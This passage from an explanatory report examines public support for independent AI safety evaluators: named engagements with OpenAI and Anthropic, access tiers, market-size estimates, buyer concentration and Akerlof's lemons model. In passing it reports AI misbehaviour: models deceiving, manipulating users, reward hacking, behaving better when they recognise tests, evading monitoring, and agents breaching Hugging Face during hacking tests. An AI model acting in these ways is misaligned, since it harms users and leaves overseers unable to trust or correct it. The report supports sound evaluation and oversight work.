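# Public support for independent AI safety evaluators: market structure, procurement, investment and talent

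## What independent AI evaluators do and what public support means

An independent AI evaluator, usually called a third-party evaluator, is an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build, or checks the safety practices of the company that built them. Most of the public debate concerns evaluators of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These evaluators are one part of AI assurance, the wider field of measuring and reporting whether AI systems are trustworthy, which also includes software tools, advice and certification.

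Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI independently, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes legislation on AI verification. The evaluators all need a developer's consent to see anything the public cannot. During 2026 several developers, the White House, California and a group of nearly 30 countries supported more independent evaluation, so governments now have to decide whether to pay for any of it.

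### One engagement, step by step

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce in November 2026, gives the terms of one engagement in unusual detail. Under the agreement, Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks, starting in early December.

OpenAI and Transluce first agreed that Transluce would examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The study is therefore mostly of OpenAI's tests and only partly of its models. Its question is narrow and leaves out what OpenAI does with the results. The two organisations intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include how results inform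 release decisions, according to an OpenAI post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and to each model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before an answer). They can also see selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents, which set out a developer's argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee beforehand. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. If the team wants to see more partway through, it has to ask OpenAI, which decides whether to allow it.

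Testing a model usually means giving it questions or staged situations and analysing its responses. In this case, much of the team's work is reading OpenAI's evaluations to review their scope and quality, though it can also run some of its own on the available models.

Disagreements over access or redactions go to a contact person at OpenAI, then to its executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee receives the complete findings, but the public does not. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI reads it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about internal-only models. This last restriction probably matters most to outside readers, because they know least about those models. Transluce's main way of offsetting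 these limits is to list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

Evaluators also have to protect confidential information internally. At METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that appears in most of the events below, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's output. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

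### Capability tests, safeguard tests and audits

A capability test measures what a system can do, especially in fields such as hacking or biology, where skill can be dangerous. OpenAI had outside groups assess GPT-5 in areas including offensive cybersecurity, planning laboratory work and autonomy over long tasks. Evaluators use similar methods to study behaviour, such as whether a model lies or takes actions nobody assigned it. The distinction matters because a model that can break into a network will not necessarily do so unprompted.

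Such tests can find less when evaluators have little time with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. NPR reported that SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

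In a safeguard test, evaluators try to defeat the protections around a model: its refusals of dangerous requests, the software that monitors it, and the limits on what it is allowed to access. METR, for instance, has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring. Capability and safeguard results are hard to interpret separately, because a weak model needs few safeguards, while a model with dangerous skills may be acceptable to release, but only if its safeguards hold.

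Audits of company practice cover the organisation as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Within an audit, the paper distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation. The distinction matters to anyone paying for an audit, because a developer can pass every verification of its claims and still have claimed too little.

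METR reports that when it reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models, the non-public evidence was organisational and consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied the approach to several developers at once. Each gave METR its most capable internal models and information on how it used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public version.

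Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Mallen still thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited what he called pretty strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. Public money would therefore buy evidence of uneven strength, and some of it might pay for better methods.

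### Developers, outsiders and government institutes

Developers test their own systems and have more access to them than anyone else. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes the standard complaint from Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who said at a workshop that year that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues identify two problems with this. A developer's staff may fail to imagine the risks, which groupthink makes worse, and because the company wants to ship, its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. An outsider who works with several developers can also compare them and carry lessons from one to another, which no internal team can do.

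Government institutes are a third group. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. A government can thus spend on evaluation without supporting a single outside firm, simply by hiring testers itself. Brundage and colleagues would rather not rely on that alone, since they doubt that governments will have enough expertise, capacity and agility. (Many of the paper's contributors work at evaluators or would-be auditors, so they have a stake in the answer.)

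An evaluator can be hard to distinguish from a contractor. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, is an AI research lab whose tools analyse the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. This may well make the models safer, but it resembles ordinary consulting, which a developer has good reason to pay for itself.

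### Levels of access

Access means what an evaluator may see and use. At the lowest level, an evaluator tests the released product through the same interface as any customer. At the next level, it can test an unreleased model for a few days, usually still through an external interface. At a higher level, it can also see internal documents and records and interview staff. At the highest level, called embedding, evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that embedding attracts interest because much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, while earlier third-party work mostly tested models from outside before deployment.

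Anthropic is building its own three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. Giving evaluators more freedom to publish as their access increases is sensible, because deep access mainly benefits the company if they can't publish what they find.

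Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much assurance they provide, rather than by how much access auditors get, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they called the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors still trust much of what the company tells them. At the second, auditors rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

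### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that during 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

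On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with the consulting firm and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

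More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed standards that same day in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions: independence, a mix of evaluators with differing views, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. To be independent, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

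The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump signed the voluntary accord with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended and reports to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes neither a common auditor appointed by government nor a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and, within wide limits, its own test.

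The two developers have since carried out their pledges differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions.

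OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR's first task covers a single large training run. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi sees a larger gap in that none of the four engagements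 checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This looks right from the published scopes, and checking those commitments is the job in which an outsider is hardest to replace.

California, meanwhile, has passed laws on standards for evaluators and on a public registry of them.

### What public support would mean

The usual economic argument for public support is market failure, in which private buying and selling provides too little of something that society values above its cost, or provides it at too low a quality. One cause is an external benefit, which here means a gain from an evaluation that goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a hypothetical evaluation costs $2 million and saves the developer $1.5 million in later repairs, while hospitals and banks that use the model gain $3 million from learning its faults. The developer will not buy the evaluation because it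 would lose money, even though the total benefit of $4.5 million is more than twice the cost.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published test method comes close to meeting this definition, but a confidential report to a board does not.

Quality is hidden when buyers cannot tell good work from bad, even after paying for it. A careless evaluation and a careful one can both end in a clean report. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in the market for AI itself, where responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply. Evaluations help with that problem only if someone can judge their quality.

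Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. If the developer in the invented example would have commissioned the work anyway, for example to satisfy an insurer, the government's $2 million produced no additional work.

Public support comes in three kinds. Customer policy means buying evaluations or requiring them of government suppliers. Investment policy means giving grants, prizes or computing time, or taking shares in a company. Talent policy means training, recruiting, certifying or retaining the people who carry out evaluations.

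Private money is already arriving, so it is harder than it was a year earlier to show that public money would fund work that would not happen otherwise. But the developers chose the evaluators and agreed the scope of each engagement, so the work most likely to go undone is the work developers do not want, and more money may not fix that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change it. If he is right, a grant to an evaluator that developers will not give access achieves little, and a government might do better to use its power as a customer or lawmaker. Should the public pay for independent evaluation at all, and if so, for which work and through which of the three channels?

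## Who buys and who sells AI evaluations

Published figures for this market run from about £1 billion to $276 billion, largely because they measure different things. For example, Coval, which raised $28 million in July 2026 according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), sells a platform for testing AI voice agents. Its customers may well be testing their own products, with no outside evaluator involved. METR tests only other organisations' models, but its funding comes mostly from donations. A survey of assurance sales would include Coval and leave out METR, and a list of third-party evaluators would probably do the opposite.

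Anyone measuring the market has to decide whether to count advice and software as well as testing, whether testers must be independent of developers, and whether to include nonprofits. They also have to decide whether to count work on frontier models, on the many products that other firms build on them, or both. A government thinking about frontier evaluators needs a narrow definition that covers only outside organisations, commercial or not, that test frontier models or check their developers' practices. Most available statistics cover a much wider market.

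### The British count

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). Relative to the size of its economy, the UK had a larger AI assurance market than the US, Germany or France.

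Only 84 of the 524 firms (16%) specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Most of the specialists are very small, yet together they account for £0.36 billion, or 36% of the value. The department also sees this group's growth, from 17 firms in a 2023 government study to 84, as a sign that the market is expanding fast. Some of that increase could come from a more thorough search or a different definition of the group in the second study.

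The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimates for the department. Its summary, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, gives the £1.01 billion total and mentions interviews with people in the industry, but does not explain how the consultancy separated assurance from the other work of developers and diversified firms. How it did this could change the total substantially, since nearly two thirds of the value comes from firms outside the specialist group.

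The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the usual figure of 524 in its foreword, but a few paragraphs later it attributes "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" to the department's 2024 analysis. It does not reconcile the two figures, and no combination of the four categories adds up to 161. The lower figure may leave out foreign-owned suppliers, since it is described as "UK-based", but this is a guess. The 524 figure is safer to cite because its components are public.

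The roadmap describes third-party firms as "a relatively small portion" of the market but gives no figure. The specialists' £0.36 billion is a poor estimate of their share, because British suppliers sell training, consulting and software as well as tests, and some of the diversified firms may also do independent work. The department also left out nonprofits, universities and research institutes, on the grounds that they do not provide commercial services. This excludes most organisations of the kind that evaluate frontier models, so the £1.01 billion is almost useless as a guide to their finances.

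### Three forecasts

Frontier Economics projected that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, the UK government roadmap gave a figure of £18.8 billion for the UK in the same year. The investment firm Juniper Ventures has put the worldwide market at $276 billion by 2030.

Both British forecasts start from £1.01 billion. Reaching £6.53 billion takes growth of about 18.5% a year for eleven years, and reaching £18.8 billion takes about 30.5%. The lower forecast extends the growth of the previous five years and allows for many of today's obstacles to remain. The higher one holds only if the obstacles to widespread AI adoption go away. Companies buy assurance because they use AI, so the £18.8 billion figure is mostly a forecast of AI adoption.

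The department's ministerial foreword said the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", but in the analysis that follows, the existing trend alone leads to roughly that figure. A £6.5 billion market in 2035 would therefore not be evidence that a government support programme had any effect.

Juniper's figure covers the whole world and a date five years earlier, so it does not directly contradict the British ones, but it looks very high. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* puts all enterprise spending on AI at $37 billion in 2025, and the entire global testing, inspection and certification industry at over $400 billion. To reach Juniper's figure, AI assurance would have to grow within five years to more than seven times what enterprises spent on AI in 2025.

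None of the forecasters is disinterested. Frontier Economics worked for a department whose stated aim was to grow the sector, and an investment firm gains when others believe in the market it invests in. More importantly, none of the three numbers is an estimate of how much anyone will pay for an outsider to examine a frontier model.

### Nonprofits, start-ups and consultancies

CNBC (2026) described the organisations that examine frontier models as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, plus large professional firms such as Accenture.

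METR, a registered US charity in Berkeley, California, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. On 14 August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, taken from METR's most recent tax filing. METR has become much richer, but the comparison somewhat overstates its growth, because a commitment can cover several years and the 2024 figure covers one. For example, in October 2024 the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding collective, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND (RAND, 2024). METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its own share at about $17 million, which is more than its total contributions for that year, so some of the grant must have been recorded in other years.

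METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the EU. It therefore already receives modest amounts of public money. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for use of a model, so this amounts to a subsidy in kind, which the developers could withdraw.

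Vals AI is a commercial start-up that builds tests of how well models handle work in fields such as law and finance. It keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Model developers pay Vals to test their models, which its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, compares to students paying to sit a college entrance exam. In August 2026, Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vals says its revenue has grown to eight times its total for 2025, but it gives no dollar figure, so its revenue may still be small. Its staff grew during the year from eight to 25, according to Inc. Russia, or to roughly 30, according to a later CNBC report.

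Investors fund Vals and donors fund METR, probably because Vals's results are more commercially useful to developers. A developer can use a good score on legal work to sell its model to law firms, and a bad one to improve the model. It has much less commercial use for a finding that its internal agents could evade its monitoring, and some reason to prefer that nobody publishes one.

Transluce is a nonprofit, like METR. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the field's industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, according to NPR. Apollo Research, another of the small groups that CNBC named, works with developers including OpenAI. Irregular is a security company that tests frontier models' hacking skills. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) employs a director of standards and seems to work more on how others should evaluate than on selling evaluations itself.

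Larger companies also sell evaluations, usually as a sideline. Scale AI mainly supplies data for training models. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, as reported in FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. A company that sells training data to developers and then grades the resulting models has an obvious conflict of interest. Accenture entered the market through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest $1 billion over five years, and each investment would be about fourteen times METR's recent fundraising.

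Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai that the developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and three of the four companies called the estimate too low. Even 373 is over seven times the number of people on METR's staff.

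### Who pays, who permits and who uses the results

Unlike in most markets, one party often pays for a frontier AI evaluation while another uses it, and a third has to give permission.

Donors sometimes pay for evaluations that a regulator uses. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when a user made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by over 50 percentage points, which probably benefited Gemini's users. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, then gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation evaluations for the European AI Office, and gave another nonprofit, Apart Research, $200,000 for similar work. A survey of commercial sales would not count these grants.

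Frontier developers are the most important customers even when they pay nothing, because they control the models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as developers it has worked with on pilot risk assessments.

Firms that deploy AI far outnumber frontier developers, and they need to know whether a particular product works for their customers. A frontier developer's general test results are little help with that. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence designs such evaluations, described to Fathom an automotive client worried that an AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No existing test covered this, so her team had to invent one. She says she has to work out with the client what "good" means in every engagement. This approach produces relevant tests, but growth is slow because each job starts from nothing and nobody can compare the results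 with another firm's.

Many deployers also do not know what services they can buy. In a survey of business leaders by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. Demand is strongest in industries that were already doing audits before AI. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the specialist firms' main customers, and reports that most buyers want to protect their reputation.

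Insurers seem to be potential buyers more than actual ones. They could use evaluations to decide whom to cover and at what price, and Fathom lists them among those who would rely on the evidence. But nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, and this leaves insurers with little basis for covering the evaluators themselves. (Fathom promotes legislation to create licensed evaluators, so it has reason to stress what the present market lacks.)

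Governments are small buyers of AI evaluations. The US Defense Department gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a method for testing large language models, and Vals runs an evaluation programme for federal agencies. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that without outside evaluators, governments would have to build costly testing operations of their own. Scale AI would profit if governments accepted this argument, but its point about cost is fair.

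### How concentrated the buyers are

The number of buyers matters because an evaluator with few customers risks losing much of its income if it offends one. Economists measure buyer concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each buyer's percentage share of total spending. A single buyer gives 100², or 10,000, the maximum. If *n* buyers spend equal amounts, the index is 10,000 divided by *n*.

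Suppose, hypothetically, that five frontier developers each account for 20% of spending on frontier evaluations, and that 200 banks, hospitals and other deployers each account for 0.5% of spending on tests of AI products. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of buyer concentration is 5 × 20², or 2,000, in the first market and 200 × 0.5², or 50, in the second. An evaluator that sells equally to every buyer in its market would lose a fifth of its income if one of the five developers stopped buying, but only half a percent if one of the 200 deployers did.

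The index is lowest when the five developers have equal shares. With hypothetical shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it would be 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850, equivalent to about three and a half equal buyers.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an evaluator's worry about giving an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. The index for the whole market would not show this reliance, because an evaluator can have only one buyer even when the market has many.

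The index also understates the problem because it measures spending, not access. Only OpenAI can give an evaluator access to an unreleased OpenAI model, so an index of access for that model would be 10,000, the maximum, however many customers the evaluator has. METR takes no money from developers but still needs their consent to test their unreleased models.

### What keeps new evaluators out

Some barriers to entry are ordinary costs. Running a large test on a capable model takes a lot of computing power, and the bill rises as tests become longer and harder. Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, received a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that his team would have to buy information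 about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A hypothetical test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model, and the upper figure is more than a quarter of what METR raised in 2024.

Expertise is scarce because testing a medical or insurance product takes people who know medicine or insurance as well as machine learning. A new evaluator must also protect confidential information. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organisation without METR's record or security staff.

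Reputation further protects established evaluators. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A large company therefore tends to call one of the few evaluators it has heard of. Open-ended legal liability also discourages new entrants, especially small firms that could not survive a lawsuit.

Shared tools reduce some of these costs. METR and RAND promised to publish the methods from their joint project so that newer organisations could build on them. METR has since released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations. At least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A new evaluator with Hawk and a grant could start testing public models fairly quickly.

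Access to unreleased models is harder to get, and money helps less. Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days with a model, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a query cap, which they reach before they can finish a thorough test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests all exist because companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. I doubt that voluntary access explains the price of software flaws, but it does seem to explain the time limits and query caps.

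*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the barriers that money removes from those it does not. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. In the twelve African evaluation projects studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. Kenya's AI safety institute, for instance, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international testing exercise in 2025, but there is no record of it running the models. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definition, since the study counts evaluators as independent only if they can run and continue their tests without a provider's approval.

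The distinction still helps show what a grant can do. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will. They treat computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR controls its $71 million but does not fully control its free tokens. A government could replace the tokens with cash and pay for staff, security and test materials, but the evaluator would still have to ask the developer for access to the model.

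## How evaluators differ from sellers of security products

Some proposals for supporting AI evaluators borrow from the security industry. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) groups security software, audit tools and software for identifying AI-generated content into one market for "AI assurance technologies". It estimates that British firms could earn almost $24 billion a year from this market by 2030, by applying the UK's 8.5% share of the global cybersecurity market to Juniper's $276 billion forecast. It recommends seed grants, free computing time, prizes and mandatory standards. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) also compares AI assurance with cybersecurity, whose growth has created jobs across the UK.

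Whether such a programme would help a group like METR depends on how closely the group's work resembles a security firm's. A security firm might sell software that blocks attempts to trick a bank's AI assistant into leaking customer data, while an evaluator examines frontier models for dangerous abilities. Their staff may have similar skills, but their economics differ in seven ways.

| | Seller of AI security software | Frontier evaluator |
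|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Mainly the customer | Largely people who did not pay |
| How many can buy? | Any firm that runs AI systems | A few developers, plus donors and governments |
| Does one product serve many customers? | Yes, with small changes | Tools and questions can, but findings cover one system |
| Does the seller need the subject's permission? | The subject is the customer, so the sale includes it | Yes, for anything unreleased |
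| Does bad news harm the payer? | Rarely, since a warning helps the customer | Often, if the developer pays |
| Does quality show after purchase? | Sometimes, after an attack | Rarely |
| Can investors expect growth? | Yes, if the product sells widely | Only modest growth, unless it sells software or benchmarks |

### Benefits, buyers and permission

A bank that installs security software suffers fewer leaks, so it can weigh the price against its own likely losses. The software also benefits other people, but the bank has little reason to pay for that benefit. *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes an early version of this problem. Computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but they were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. Still, the buyer's own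 protection is often enough to sell a security product. With a frontier evaluation, much of the benefit goes to the model's users and to possible victims of its misuse, few of whom could commission the work themselves.

The security firm can also sell its software to any business with an AI assistant, while a frontier evaluator depends on a handful of developers. A customer such as a bank owns the system that the software protects, so buying the software also gives the firm permission to work on that system. An evaluator needs the developer's consent even when someone else pays, and may still need it after the test. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as thezvi reports, bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

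Even testers of released models, who need no prior consent, risk losing access or facing legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note.

### What one more customer costs

Suppose a company spends £5 million building security software and sells it to 400 customers for £50,000 each (all figures are invented). Its revenue is £20 million, which leaves £15 million after the building cost, and it must still pay for sales, support and updates from that. The first hundred customers cover the building cost. Each later sale adds close to £50,000 because, as Anderson explains, the first copy of a software package may cost millions while further copies cost very little.

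Suppose an evaluator carries out ten engagements at £400,000 each, and each takes £300,000 of staff time. It earns £4 million, spends £3 million on staff and has £1 million left for computing power, security, insurance and rent. An eleventh engagement would add only £100,000 to that £1 million, because staff have to do the work again.

| Invented example | Revenue | Building or staff cost | Left over |
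|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 400 customers | £20m | £5m | £15m |
| Software, 800 customers | £40m | £5m | £35m |
| Evaluator, 10 engagements | £4m | £3m | £1m |
| Evaluator, 20 engagements | £8m | £6m | £2m |

The evaluator would need 150 engagements to have £15 million left over. At £150,000 per employee per year, that means 300 evaluators, more than six times METR's current staff. If its only customers were five frontier developers, each would have to buy 30 engagements.

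Earlier findings do little to reduce the work of evaluating a new version of a system. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a fresh review. This should give evaluators plenty of repeat business, but Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

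These figures make the evaluator a poor venture investment but a fairly safe small business. If the software company found only 60 customers, it would bring in £3 million and lose £2 million, whereas the evaluator covers its staff costs from the first engagement. Investors accept the software company's risk because the possible gain is so large, though even a popular product may not deliver it. Anderson notes that pure price competition pushes revenue down towards the cost of one more copy, which for software is almost nothing. Successful firms avoid this by making it expensive for customers to switch, or by charging each buyer according to what the product is worth to them.

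Better tools would make the evaluator somewhat more like the software company. Suppose it spends £2 million on automation that cuts staff costs from £300,000 to £200,000 per engagement. It would recover the money after 20 engagements, or two years at its present rate. Five evaluators of the same size sharing the tool would recover it in about five months. This is a good reason to pay once for common testing software, such as METR's Hawk, rather than leave each evaluator to write its own.

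Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest a billion dollars, so large sums can evidently flow into labour-intensive evaluation when a developer wants it. Accenture is a consulting firm used to selling staff time, and it starts with a guaranteed customer. Anthropic is funding the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Such funding is little help to an evaluator whose work developers do not want.

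### Security buyers cannot judge quality either

A company that installs security software and suffers no breach may have bought a good product, or it may not have attracted a capable attacker. Anderson and Moore write that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn no reward for strengthening their code. The security market is therefore not a good model for evaluators in this respect.

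*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, gives the standard explanation of how hidden quality affects a market. A "lemon" is a bad used car. In Akerlof's model, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner knows a car's quality and values the car at that amount, while buyers would value it at one and a half times as much, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see the quality of a particular car, so they can offer only one price for all of them.

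At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. A lower price drives out the best of the remaining cars. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so no trade takes place, even though every trade would have benefited both sides.

Real markets seldom disappear altogether, partly because of institutions Akerlof lists, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. A software company can promise a refund if its product fails, but an evaluator can hardly guarantee that a model is safe. Brand names work because disappointed customers stop buying, but a developer may be disappointed with an evaluation precisely because it was accurate.

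Akerlof's lemons model describes only part of the problem with having developers pay their evaluators. The buyers in his model want a good car but can't recognise one, whereas a developer may easily recognise a lenient evaluator and prefer it. Better information about evaluators would help a hospital that wants an honest test of a diagnostic product, but it could also help a developer find the most lenient evaluator.

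### Laboratories that vendors pay

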